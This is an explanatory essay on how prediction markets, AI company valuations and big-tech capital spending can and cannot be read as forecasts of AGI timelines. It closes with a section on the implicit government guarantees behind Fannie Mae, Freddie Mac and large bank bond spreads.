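Central banks buy bonds and sometimes shares, but they do not trade on prediction markets, so official purchases don't distort the price of a bet on AI. The two largest of these markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, offer contracts on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI as capable as a person at most intellectual work. Metaculus and Manifold collect forecasts on the same subject without real money. The prices look much easier to interpret than bond yields, but few people trade the real-money contracts, and these depend on whether one company makes an announcement, which a government could prevent or delay.

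### What the contracts and questions ask

Kalshi's contract pays $1 if OpenAI announces by a given date that it has achieved AGI. In spring 2026, Kalshi's odds were 15 percent for an announcement before 2027, 26 percent before 2028 and 44 percent before 2030, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*. These prices imply about a 13 percent chance of an announcement in each year from 2027 to 2029 if there has been none by then, so traders seem not to have favored any particular year. Polymarket's similar contract for announcements by the end of 2026 traded near 13 cents in June, according to Struct, a site that lists Polymarket trades.

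Neither rule defines AGI. OpenAI could make the announcement early to attract investors or avoid it for legal reasons, and a system built by another company would not count. Excluding other companies is a serious gap because The Information reported that two Manifold markets had Google DeepMind as the favourite to develop AGI first. OpenAI also has a business relationship with Kalshi, which Dina (2026), in *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*, describes as OpenAI's first partnership with a regulated betting exchange. The deal concerned football, and nothing suggests that it affected the AGI contract.

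Metaculus has much more detailed rules, which Manifold's play-money market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, and assemble a model Ferrari when connected to suitable robotic hardware. It must also average 90 percent on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75 percent in every subject, and solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. A credible statement by the developer can settle the question without a demonstration, as can a majority vote by a committee of the question's author and two AI experts.

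The table compares these forecasts with one from LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) contrasts LEAP's definition with the lack of one in the *State of AI Report*, which predicted AGI in 2027.

| Forecast | Event | Probability or date |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, June 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2026 | About 13% |
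| Kalshi, spring 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 | 44% |
| Metaculus, late 2026 | One system meets all four conditions | Median April 2030 |
| Manifold, spring 2026 | Same as Metaculus | Mean 2036 |
| LEAP, June 2026 | AI outperforms top experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of a human | Median 2050 |

The Metaculus date is from the question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which has about 1,900 forecasters. Manifold's date is later under the same rules, partly because it is a mean, which gives more weight than Metaculus's median to the chance of a very late arrival. The Manifold market also had only 23 traders, so the gap is weak evidence of what informed people believe. LEAP's date is twenty years later than Metaculus's. Different participants may explain some of that, but LEAP also requires AI to be affordable and to beat leading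 experts at almost everything that can be done without a body.

None of these events is the same as transformative AI. A system that automated most research but could not assemble a model car would fail the Metaculus test while changing the economy, and a system could pass without having much effect on growth. On another question, Metaculus users expected the world economy to be growing by about 7.4 percent a year five years after AGI, with a middle range of 3.4 to 11.6 percent. This estimate is rough because only 35 people had answered. Growth that fast would be extraordinary, but it is far below the 30 percent in Chow and colleagues' definition. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a group of only seven traders gave a 76 percent chance that the system that settles the main question would not deserve to be called AGI.

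### Why distant dates distort prices

The money tied up in a contract could earn a return elsewhere. Suppose that return is 5 percent a year and the platform pays no interest. A contract certain to pay $1 in nine years is worth only 64 cents today, because 64 cents invested at 5 percent would grow to a dollar by then. If the event has a 40 percent chance of happening, a buyer should pay at most 40 percent of 64 cents, or about 26 cents. Anyone who read that price as a probability would underestimate the chance by 14 percentage points.

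But the price need not fall to 26 cents. Each buyer of a Yes contract must be matched with a buyer of a No contract, and together they put up the full dollar that the winner will receive. With a 60 percent chance of paying out, the No contract is worth 39 cents today. The pair costs a dollar but is worth only 64 cents, so if everyone agreed that the chance was 40 percent, nobody would open a new position.

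It therefore makes sense to open a new position only for people who strongly disagree with the market price. If the Yes price is 40 cents, buying Yes makes sense only for people who put the chance above 62 percent, and buying No only for people who put it below 7 percent. Everyone in between can earn more elsewhere, so the price doesn't reflect their opinions.

This gap narrows if the platform pays interest on money held in contracts. The next table shows when someone who thinks the chance is 40 percent would buy either contract in that case.

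| Interest paid by the platform | Buys Yes if its price is below | Buys No if the Yes price is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26 cents | 61 cents |
| 2% | 31 cents | 54 cents |
| 4% | 37 cents | 45 cents |
| 5% | 40 cents | 40 cents |

If the platform pays no interest, this trader has no reason to correct a price between 26 and 61 cents. If it matches the return available elsewhere, that range disappears. Traders still have to trust the platform to survive for nine years and to apply its rules as they expect.

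Contracts on whether something will happen before a deadline have a further bias toward Yes, because Yes can pay as soon as the event happens, while buyers of No must wait for the deadline. Kalshi has a contract on whether Elon Musk will visit Mars before he dies or before August 2099, whichever comes first. In April 2026, according to a dataset on Hugging Face, Yes last traded at 11 cents and No cost 90 cents. Someone certain that Musk would never go could make 10 cents on each No contract, but if the wait lasted thirty years, the return would be 0.35 percent a year before any interest. The price could therefore stay at 11 cents even if almost every trader thought the chance was close to zero. Long-dated AGI contracts may overstate the chance of AGI for the same reason.

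Paying interest doesn't correct for the possibility that a dollar will be worth much less if the event happens. Suppose again that AI has a 40 percent chance of arriving. In a quarter of the cases where it arrives, everyone dies before the contract settles. In another quarter, people become ten times richer, so with log utility an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to them. The Yes contract then has an expected value of 0.21 in today's dollars, and the No contract 0.60. Even with full interest, Yes would trade at 0.21/(0.21 + 0.60), or about 26 cents.

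This would matter a great deal for a contract on 30 percent growth but little for one on an announcement by OpenAI, because winners of the OpenAI contract would probably collect before the world had changed much. The problem is most extreme for forecasts of extinction, where it arises even on platforms that don't use money. Metaculus users gave a 1 percent chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI, but if that happened, nobody would be left to score the forecast, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would answer zero.

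### How little money is at stake

The largest sums on prediction markets go to sport. People bet $5.7 billion on the 2026 World Cup final through Kalshi and Polymarket, according to a headline in Fortune. They bet much less on AI, and most of that was on events a few days or weeks away.

| Event | Amount traded |
|---|---|
| Release of one OpenAI model, late 2025 | Nearly $10 million |
| Rental prices of AI chips, Kalshi, to 27 July 2026 | $4.4 million |
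| Anthropic has the best AI model at the end of June 2026, Polymarket | $1.82 million |
| OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2025, Polymarket | $358,000 |
| Anthropic's valuation when it goes public, Polymarket, to early November 2026 | $319,000 |
| OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2026, Polymarket, to June 2026 | $78,000 |

The figure for Anthropic's valuation is from Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* The latest 25 trades that Struct listed in June for the contract on an AGI announcement in 2026 spanned six days and totaled less than $300.

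With so little money involved, a wrong price can last. In late 2025, The Information reported odds of 11 to 15 percent that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026. By June, almost half the year had passed without an announcement, but the Polymarket price was still about 13 cents. News of better models may have kept it up. Still, traders who thought an announcement was very unlikely could have bought No at 88 cents and earned about 14 percent by the end of December. But the contract had only about $9,000 of liquidity, so the profit would probably have been little more than $1,000, hardly enough to justify a professional's time.

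### What is known about accuracy

Prediction markets have done well on some questions that settle within months. Siemroth (2018), in *The informational content of prices when policy makers react to financial markets*, cites successful forecasts of elections, project deadlines and whether scientific studies would replicate. Metaculus also has a good record on the questions it has settled. But Sarma and colleagues warn that skill at short-term questions may not carry over to unprecedented events. They point to a tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) disagreed substantially about AI risks even after months of discussion.

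A short horizon doesn't guarantee accuracy when few people trade. Fortune (2026) reported that the research firm Allium found Kalshi's contracts on chip rental prices were typically about 10 percent away from the final price two days before closing. The AGI contracts provide almost no evidence about accuracy over long horizons. Polymarket's 2025 contract had fallen to a tenth of a cent by the end, but that shows only that traders could tell by then that OpenAI had not made an announcement.

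The forecasting record on AI progress is worse than on most other subjects. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) points out that leading forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 2026, and that it solved one that year.

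These results suggest that forecasts for a fixed milestone tend to be too late, whereas using an easier milestone as a proxy for transformative AI makes the forecast too early. Nobody knows which error is larger, so an observer can't assume they cancel out.

Metaculus's forecasts have also moved back and forth. The median forecast for general AI was around 2070 in 2020 and 4 April 2030 in an early 2025 snapshot. It was about 2033 by early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, and back to 15 April 2030 by late 2026. A move of about three years in each direction within two years shows that the evidence constrains the date only weakly, even though forecasters should update when they learn something.

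AI systems that forecast as well as the best people may eventually replace some of these markets, since they can answer any question without tying up traders' money. But according to Alexander, these systems have also underestimated AI progress, so they do not yet solve the most important problem for forecasting AI timelines.

### Manipulation and inside information

Sarma and colleagues note that people with stakes in AI companies may want to move prices to influence public beliefs about timelines. With $9,000 of liquidity in the contract, a company could raise the apparent odds of AGI for less than the cost of an advertisement. Other traders could profit by pushing the price back, but the small sums involved would discourage them, just as they discourage traders from correcting honest mistakes.

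Some traders can also influence the event itself. In June 2026 a headline in Fortune's *Kalshi* reported accusations that a Spanish football club had bet $600,000 on its own relegation. OpenAI can settle the AGI contract more easily than a club can get itself relegated, because it only has to issue a press release. At current volumes the winnings would be negligible for OpenAI, but they might tempt an employee who knew in advance what the release would say.

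Employees may already be trading on what they know about nearer events. The Information reported that companies were scrambling to stop staff from betting on confidential information, and a later headline concerned suspicious bets on OpenAI and Google. Inside information can make a price more accurate, especially in the days before a model's release. It helps much less with a contract on 2030, because even OpenAI's employees don't know when the company will announce AGI. Insider trading can also drive away outsiders, who don't want to trade against people who know the answer.

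### How governments affect the contracts

Regulators influence which contracts exist and who can trade them. Kalshi is a regulated exchange, and Polymarket sends American traders to a separate site, which leaves fewer people on each site to correct prices. Platforms can also halt trading, as Kalshi did with flight cancellation contracts in July 2026, according to Fortune. A government that objected to bets on its own plans could press a platform to do the same, removing the forecast when it was most useful.

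Secrecy has a more direct effect, because both the Metaculus question and the OpenAI contracts require a public announcement. If a government built AGI in 2029 and revealed it in 2033, the Metaculus question would record 2033. Metaculus users gave an 11 percent chance that a government project would develop the first AGI. If such a project kept its success secret for four years, the average announcement date would be about five months later than the average arrival date. A few officials might bet on what they knew, but they would risk prosecution to win very little.

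A government could also affect how a contract settles by changing what a company is allowed to do. It could delay a model's release, classify OpenAI's results, or take over the company and forbid an announcement. The price might then fall because traders expected tighter control, even if they thought the technology was arriving sooner.

### Whether contracts can measure state support

Contracts on government action could help correct share prices for state support. In the earlier example, an AI company has a 25 percent chance of success, which would make its share worth $100. If it fails, there is a 50 percent chance of a rescue that would make the share worth $90. The overall chance of a rescue is therefore 37.5 percent, and the share's expected value is $58.75.

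Suppose a contract paying $1 if the government rescues the company trades at 37.5 cents. Multiplying that by $90 gives $33.75, the part of the share price that comes from the guarantee. Subtracting this from the share price leaves $25, which implies the correct 25 percent chance of success. The correction works even if investors value money more in a crisis, when rescues are likely. The contract's price would then overstate the probability of a rescue, but the guarantee's part of the share price would be inflated by the same proportion.

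An error in the contract's price would carry over almost one for one to the estimate. If the price were 10 cents too high, the observer would subtract $9 too much and estimate a 16 percent chance of success instead of 25. As the table on interest shows, the price of a contract that settles in nine years can easily be off by more than that. The observer would also need to know the size of the rescue, which a Yes or No contract can't show. A set of contracts on different amounts could, but it would divide an already small group of traders further.

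The definition of a rescue causes another problem, because a government can help a company with loans, orders or tax credits that the contract's rules might not cover. An implicit guarantee may also work without any rescue. Lenders who expect the government to step in charge less, and the cheaper loans may keep the company alive. The contract would then settle as No even though state support had raised the share price for years.

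Questions about broader government action already exist. Metaculus users' median forecast for the launch of a project towards AGI on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo projects was February 2028, with a middle range from July 2026 to July 2033. This is a useful sign that forecasters expect governments to get involved, but it comes from 91 people and doesn't cover which companies would gain. Markets can also cover government action against companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported that prediction markets implied the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic would do the company little harm, and called this surprising but persuasive.

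Conditional contracts can give the wrong sign when used to estimate how much a rescue would add to a company's value. An observer might compare two contracts, one on the company's value if the government rescues it and one on its value if the government does not. The platform would refund bets on the contract whose condition was not met. For example, a company might have a 30 percent chance of a crisis, with shares worth $100 if there is no crisis, $60 in a crisis with a rescue and $20 in a crisis without one. If the government steps in during half of crises, the conditional prices will be $60 with a rescue and about $86 without, because the second price includes the cases where no crisis occurs. A rescue then appears to cost shareholders $26 a share, although it gains them $40 a share in any crisis.

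Alexander describes the same flaw in markets on elections and notes that platforms have been slow to offer conditional contracts, partly because refunds are awkward. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using AI forecasters and a strategy game to study the problem. In the game, they can reload a saved position, change one decision and observe its effect, which nobody can do with the rescue of a real company.

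Prices become even harder to interpret if officials use them to decide whether to act. The price of a contract that pays out if an AI company goes bankrupt might rise because traders had learned that the company was running out of money. If the high price prompted a rescue, those traders would lose their bets despite being right about the company. Siemroth calls this a self-defeating prophecy and shows in a theoretical model that it can stop prices from revealing what traders know. In the model, officials learn more from prices when their decisions have little effect on what the asset is worth. A bankruptcy contract is close to the worst case, because a rescue can make it worthless.

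## What the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic imply

Investors have put far more money into AI companies than into prediction markets. Anthropic raised about $119.5 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Polymarket's contract on an AGI announcement that year had drawn only $78,000 by June. But the price shareholders will pay depends on how likely the company is to succeed, how much money AI will make, how much of it the company will keep, and how heavily they discount distant profits, so they are not betting on a date.

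### Four unknowns in one price

As a rough approximation,

price = chance of success × value of AI profits × company's share × discount factor

Here are three invented cases. The value of AI profits is what all future profits from AI, whoever earns them, will be worth on the date they begin. The discount factor is today's value of a dollar received on that date, at a discount rate of 10 percent a year.

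| Case | Chance of success | Value of AI profits | Company's share | Discount factor | Price today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful software in 10 years | 80% | $16 trillion | 25% | 0.386 | $1.2 trillion |
| Transformative AI in 10 years | 10% | $128 trillion | 25% | 0.386 | $1.2 trillion |
| Transformative AI in 20 years | 10% | $128 trillion | 65% | 0.149 | $1.2 trillion |

An investor who expects transformative AI in ten years and one who expects it in twenty can agree on the price of OpenAI or Anthropic. Price changes are ambiguous too, because either expected profits or the discount rate may have changed. This is one reason Andrews and Farboodi studied bonds instead.

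### Peterson's reverse valuation

In October 2026, Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculated how much revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need in ten years to justify what investors had paid for them. The calculation starts from OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic's of $965 billion in May. It solves this equation for R_T, the revenue in year T:

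P = Σ [R_t × m_t / (1 + r)^t] + R_T × m_T × (1 + g) / [(r − g) × (1 + r)^T]

P is the valuation, R_t is revenue in year t, and m_t is the margin, the fraction of revenue left as cash after all costs, taxes and investment. The discount rate r includes inflation, unlike the real rates in earlier sections. The first term adds up the discounted cash from years 1 to T, and the second is the value of all later cash, which grows at a rate g forever.

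Peterson sets T to 10 years and g to 2 percent. Revenue starts at $24 billion a year for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic and grows at a constant rate. The margin rises in a straight line from −10 percent to its final level in year ten. The main calculation uses a 15 percent discount rate and a final margin of 25 percent.

| Discount rate | Margin in year ten | OpenAI's required revenue | Anthropic's required revenue |
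|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | $1,321 billion | $1,469 billion |
| 15% | 40% | $797 billion | $879 billion |
| 10% | 25% | $571 billion | $638 billion |
| 10% | 40% | $347 billion | $386 billion |

The required revenue in the first row is almost four times that in the last, although the valuations, starting revenue and technology are the same. The discount rate has the larger effect because about three quarters of the value in the main calculation comes from cash received after year ten. For each dollar of cash in year ten, the growing payments in later years add $1.94 to today's price at a 15 percent rate and $4.92 at 10 percent.

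The same equation can also give a valuation from a forecast. Suppose every investor expects OpenAI to have revenue of $571 billion and a 25 percent margin in year ten. The company would be worth $852 billion at a 10 percent discount rate but only about $380 billion at 15 percent. If investors became more willing to take risks and the rate fell from 15 to 10 percent, the price could more than double without anyone changing their forecast about AI.

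Doubling current sales, one of the few inputs anyone can observe, lowers the required revenue by only 2 to 3 percent. Halving the value of cash received after year ten raises OpenAI's required revenue to $2.17 trillion. Early losses have a smaller effect. If OpenAI lost $278 billion over the first five years, as a reported company projection suggests, its required revenue would be $1.63 trillion.

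The 40 percent margin looks optimistic. Peterson calculates comparable margins of 34.5 percent for ServiceNow, which sells software subscriptions, and 15.6 percent for the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, and it has committed to pay at least $518 billion for infrastructure over about a decade. It must pay roughly 80 percent of that even if demand is lower than expected. The discount rate is harder to judge because investors often require returns of 15 percent or more from young companies but usually accept less from large, established ones.

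Even the highest revenue requirement could be met without transformative AI. In the main calculation, the two companies together would need $2.79 trillion in revenue in 2036, about 9 percent of current US output. If the world spent $5 trillion on AI software and services that year, they would have to collect 56 percent of it, or 15 percent under the most favourable assumptions. Those would be extraordinary businesses, but the equation assumes that their cash flow grows by only 2 percent a year afterwards. The growth rate g must stay below the discount rate r, so the equation can't represent lasting growth of 30 percent a year unless r is above 30 percent.

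### Prices at the end of 2026

Both companies' valuations have since risen. OpenAI first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion but had cut its target to $1.25 trillion by late October (Dina (2026), *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). By 6 November it had raised $11 billion at that valuation (Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). It was still seeking the rest of a $20 billion round on 2 December (Pritchard (2026), *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*), so $1.25 trillion may be more than most investors will pay.

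Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). On 3 December, when the shares traded at around $120, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) put the company's value at $1.57 trillion and ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put it at nearly $2.2 trillion. The share price moved by only about 3 percent between the two reports, so the gap comes mainly from the number of shares counted. The lower value implies about 13 billion shares and the higher about 18 billion, probably because the larger count includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later.

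The next table applies the same equation to these prices, with starting revenue raised to $50 billion for OpenAI (its annualized figure for November) and $68 billion for Anthropic (four times its third-quarter revenue).

| Company and valuation | Required revenue at 15% rate, 25% margin | Required revenue at 10% rate, 40% margin |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, $1.25 trillion | $1.92 trillion | $0.50 trillion |
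| Anthropic, $1.58 trillion (13 billion shares) | $2.42 trillion | $0.63 trillion |
| Anthropic, $2.17 trillion (18 billion shares) | $3.35 trillion | $0.88 trillion |

These figures slightly overstate what Anthropic's business must earn, because part of the company's value is the cash it has just raised. Using the wrong share count would cause a much larger error, even before any error from the discount rate.

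The share price has also been very unstable. EconoTimes reports that it was about $82 in late November, so it rose by roughly 46 percent in nine days. At a 15 percent discount rate, moving all of a company's profits forward by 2.7 years would have the same effect. Investors are unlikely to have shortened their timelines that much in nine days. Anthropic joined stock indices around that time, which obliged index funds to buy its shares. The public offering had put only about 6 percent of the larger share count on the market, so modest purchases could move the price a lot.

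### Growth expectations in AI investment

One way to avoid choosing a discount rate is to look at company spending. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) study capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. They expect it to reach $755 billion in 2026 and $1,090 billion in 2027.

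A company that wants to maximise profit buys equipment until the last dollar only just pays for itself. If AI makes the equipment more productive, the company should own more of it, and in this model the ideal stock of equipment grows in proportion to productivity. Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced what wore out, the companies owned equipment worth $620 billion. Between 2024 and 2027 they will have spent $2,452 billion, partly on enlarging the stock and partly on replacing worn-out equipment, which gives

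productivity multiple = (2,452/620 + 1 − 0.25) / (1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7

The discount rate cancels out as long as it stays the same, because the calculation compares the companies' equipment before and after the change. The result also changes fairly little under other assumptions. If equipment lasted six years instead of four, the multiple would be 2.3, and if spending in 2027 were no higher than in 2026, it would be 2.4.

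On its own, this jump in the productivity of the AI sector adds only about 5 percentage points to US output by 2030. The paper's figure of 58 points requires two more jumps of the same size. The model assumes a 50 percent chance of another jump in each of two years, chosen because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty. Current investment therefore supports the 5-point figure, but the higher scenarios come mainly from the assumed odds. Even 58 points amounts to about 8 percent a year during the transition, far below 30 percent.

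Wachter and Wachter use the stock market to estimate the yearly chance of a jump in productivity after 2030. Dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were about 1 percent of share prices in May 2026. If investors require a real return of 8 percent, they must expect dividends to grow by 7 percent a year. A jump multiplies productivity by 2.7, an increase of 170 percent, so a 4 percent chance of a jump each year produces average growth of about 7 percent a year.

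This step is much weaker, because it attributes all the expected dividend growth to AI and assumes that AI leaves the required return unchanged. In the paper's own model of interest rates, expected jumps raise the required return. With moderate risk aversion and an AI-dominated economy, the safe rate rises by half a percentage point and the extra return on shares by about 3 points. Adding both to a 10 percent discount rate in Peterson's equation would almost halve the value of the same revenue. Optimism about AI can therefore hold down the share prices used to measure it.

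Heavy investment may also be a mistake. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers could be caught up in a bubble, as managers were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Companies may also be racing for a market that only one of them can win, and spending too much in total because each invests as if it will be the winner. All five companies seem to expect a large gain, since the multiple calculated for each one separately is 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle, but they could all be overestimating their own chances. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reasonably calls the spending a good measure of what AI companies believe, which is a narrower claim than that it predicts growth.

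### AI shares as insurance

AI shares can insure investors against displacement by AI, because they would pay most when those investors most needed money. Chen calculates how much this insurance value could add to share prices. In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity" that raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25 percent less. Dividends on AI shares then more than triple, while dividends on other shares rise by 20 percent.

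After such a loss, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to the household, given the risk aversion Chen assumes. If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1 percent and nobody expects extinction, investors pay 26.5 times current dividends for AI shares and 13.3 times for other shares. Most of that difference is the value of the insurance. If the singularity left the household's consumption unchanged, AI shares would cost only about 1.2 times as much as others, rather than twice as much, relative to dividends.

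An observer who overlooked the insurance would need a yearly probability of about 4 percent to explain the same doubling, four times the true figure. The chance of extinction lowers the price of AI shares, because investors who die can't benefit from the insurance. If a fifth of singularities end in extinction, AI shares cost 1.7 times as much as others.

AI agents wrote most of the paper, and according to its human-written preface, a result about whether people would try to block AI contains an error. That error doesn't affect the paper's share prices. A bigger doubt is whether the people who set share prices fear displacement this much. Wealthy investors own most shares and depend less on wages than the typical household, so the real premium is probably smaller.

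### Why faster progress could lower profits

Rapid progress might make AI companies less valuable by helping their competitors. If several companies can offer nearly the same model, customers will choose the cheapest and keep most of the gains. Cheap open-weight models push prices down further. Peterson cites figures from the cloud platform Vercel, where the number of tokens (units of text) processed by OpenAI's models nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but the value of that usage at published prices grew by only about 15 percent. This is one platform over one month, and customers may have moved to OpenAI's cheaper models, but it shows how usage can grow much faster than revenue.

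Other companies also keep some of the gains. OpenAI's GPT-5 helped the biotechnology company Ginkgo make proteins more cheaply. Ginkgo sold the resulting product, and neither company has said whether OpenAI receives a share. The robot maker Figure stopped using OpenAI's models and built its own. Almost half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through cloud marketplaces, whose owners kept about 16 percent of those sales.

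One reply is that very few companies can build the best models, since this takes enormous computing power, data that rivals lack and systems for serving millions of customers. Anthropic's sales support this so far. It held 55 percent of the business market for direct access to language models, and EconoTimes reports that its typical customer spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. AI companies can also earn money from discoveries and services instead of relying on access fees. But services alone are unlikely to be enough, because a business as large as Accenture would supply only about 3 percent of the cash that either company needs in Peterson's main calculation.

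The reply explains why AI companies might stay profitable, but it doesn't make their profits a good measure of progress. Solar panel makers lost money while their technology spread faster than expected, and the same could happen with AI. So a fall in Anthropic's share price would be weak evidence that investors expect transformative AI later.

### Why private funding rounds can overstate value

A headline valuation usually multiplies the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares. In private companies, new investors often receive preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before other shareholders receive anything. Suppose a company has 100 shares, each a 1% stake, and an investor pays $10 billion for one that carries this protection. The headline valuation is $1 trillion. If the company has an even chance of ending up worth $1 trillion or $100 billion, the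 investor gets $10 billion either way, so the price is fair. But the whole company is worth only $550 billion on average. The headline valuation is higher because it prices the other 99 shares as if they had the same protection.

Suppliers may also overpay for shares in AI companies to win orders from them. A chip maker might pay $10 billion for shares worth $8 billion if the deal brings in orders that yield $3 billion of profit. The price it pays then reflects the value of those orders as well as its opinion of the AI company. The Richmond Fed warns that if demand for AI slows, such deals could leave companies with large debts and assets worth less than they paid.

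Both problems are real, but they are too small to explain the fourfold gap in required revenue. If OpenAI's business were worth 25 percent less than the headline price, Peterson's main calculation would still require revenue of $982 billion. Listing has also reduced the problem for Anthropic. Suppliers including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought $26 billion of its shares, but they paid the same $83 a share as public investors, who bought $93.5 billion. The suppliers' money probably supported the price, though most of the demand came from buyers who had no chips or computing power to sell. OpenAI's valuation deserves more caution because the company is still private.

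### What a valuation can say about timelines

Current valuations are too high for investors to be expecting AI revenue to stagnate. If OpenAI's annual revenue of $50 billion grew by only 2 percent a year from now on, the company would be worth about $250 billion, a fifth of its latest price, even with an immediate 40 percent margin and a 10 percent discount rate. The same calculation gives $340 billion for Anthropic, at most a quarter of what its shares cost. Insurance and preferred terms might explain part of such a gap, but hardly all.

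Valuations are much less informative about whether growth will be explosive. If savers have log utility, faster growth raises a company's future profits and the rate at which investors discount them by the same amount. In Wachter and Wachter's model of interest rates, which makes a similar assumption, a claim on all future consumption is worth 49.5 times current consumption whether or not AI is likely to cause a boom. The prospect of a boom would therefore raise a company's share price only if investors expected the company to receive a growing fraction of that consumption. If people are less averse to uneven consumption than log utility implies, as Chow and colleagues' estimates suggest, a boom would raise share prices somewhat, though it is hard to predict how much.

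To infer a date from a valuation, a forecaster would need separate estimates of the company's share of AI profits and of the discount rate, and neither is known precisely enough. Raising the discount rate from 10 to 15 percent lowers the price about as much as delaying all of the company's profits by seven years.

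## Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the large banks

Reverse valuation usually assumes that investors lose their money if a company fails, but lenders to the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and to the largest American banks, expected the government to repay them. No law guaranteed this and officials often denied it, but the lenders were mostly right. The interest rates they accepted gave little warning of the 2008 crisis, and economists have since tried to measure how much the expectation of a rescue lowered those rates.

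### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Congress created Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to support home lending, but private shareholders owned them. The companies bought mortgages from banks, then kept them or resold them to investors with a promise to cover defaults. Their bonds carried a statement that the US government did not guarantee the debt, but few investors took it seriously, because both companies had federal charters and a credit line at the Treasury, and the mortgage market could hardly have worked without them.

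In 2001 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that this implicit guarantee let the companies borrow at rates about 40 basis points lower than similar private firms paid. It put the total subsidy for 2000 at $13.6 billion, including the subsidy to the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to mortgage lenders. Wayne Passmore, an economist at the Federal Reserve, also estimated an advantage of about 40 basis points in 2005. He valued the current and future subsidy at more than $100 billion and concluded that it accounted for much of the companies' stock-market value. On $1.5 trillion of debt, borrowing at 40 basis points less saves $6 billion a year. An observer who ignored the guarantee would have mistaken that saving for profit from good mortgage lending.

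By the summer of 2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of mortgages, their capital was less than 2 percent of that, and house prices were falling. Their shares had lost about 90 percent of their value in a year. Yet their long-term bonds yielded only about one percentage point more than Treasuries. If lenders had seen a 20 percent chance of failure within a year and expected to lose a quarter of their money in a failure, they would have wanted five percentage points more than Treasuries on a one-year loan.

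On 7 September 2008 the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion, later raised the limit, and had paid them a total of $187.5 billion by 2012. Bondholders received everything they were owed. Shareholders kept their shares, but the Treasury stopped the dividends and took the right to buy 79.9 percent of each company for almost nothing. Both share prices fell below a dollar the next day.

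Share prices were a much better warning than bond prices because investors expected a rescue to protect lenders first. *Bank Rescues and Bailout Expectations* (2017) compared credit spreads with share returns and found that lenders' discipline was weaker at government-sponsored enterprises, which include Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, than at investment banks. But even share prices were hard to interpret in the last weeks, when traders were mostly guessing what the government would do.

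### Bank spreads that barely responded to risk

The guarantee for large banks was vaguer. In 1984 a federal regulator, the Comptroller of the Currency, named 11 banks as too big to fail. Shareholders of those banks gained, while shareholders of those left off the list lost. Officials then stopped saying which banks were protected and adopted what economists call constructive ambiguity, rescuing some institutions and letting others fail so that investors could not count on help. In September 2008 the government saved the insurer AIG but not the investment bank Lehman Brothers.

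*The End of Market Discipline?* (Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, 2016) tested whether investors expected government support anyway. It used the spreads on unsecured American corporate bonds from 1990 to 2012 and each company's distance to default, which is roughly how many standard deviations its assets would have to fall before they no longer covered its debts. A safer company should pay a smaller spread. The table shows how much the spread fell when distance to default rose by one standard deviation.

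| Size of company, by assets | Financial companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Middle (50th to 60th percentile) | 105 basis points | 56 basis points |
| Largest tenth | 21 basis points | 49 basis points |

Size alone can't explain the difference, since large companies outside finance paid almost as much for risk as mid-sized ones did. Easier trading in large banks' bonds can't explain it either, because the study controlled for that. Credit ratings also suggest that investors were pricing in support. The rating agency Fitch gave each bank one rating that included outside help and another that ignored it, and only the first affected spreads.

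The spreads of large financial companies also changed when the government's behaviour did. After Lehman failed, they rose more than smaller companies' spreads and became more sensitive to risk. After the government rescued the investment bank Bear Stearns, and after it launched the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which put public money into banks, they fell more than smaller companies' spreads and became less sensitive to risk.

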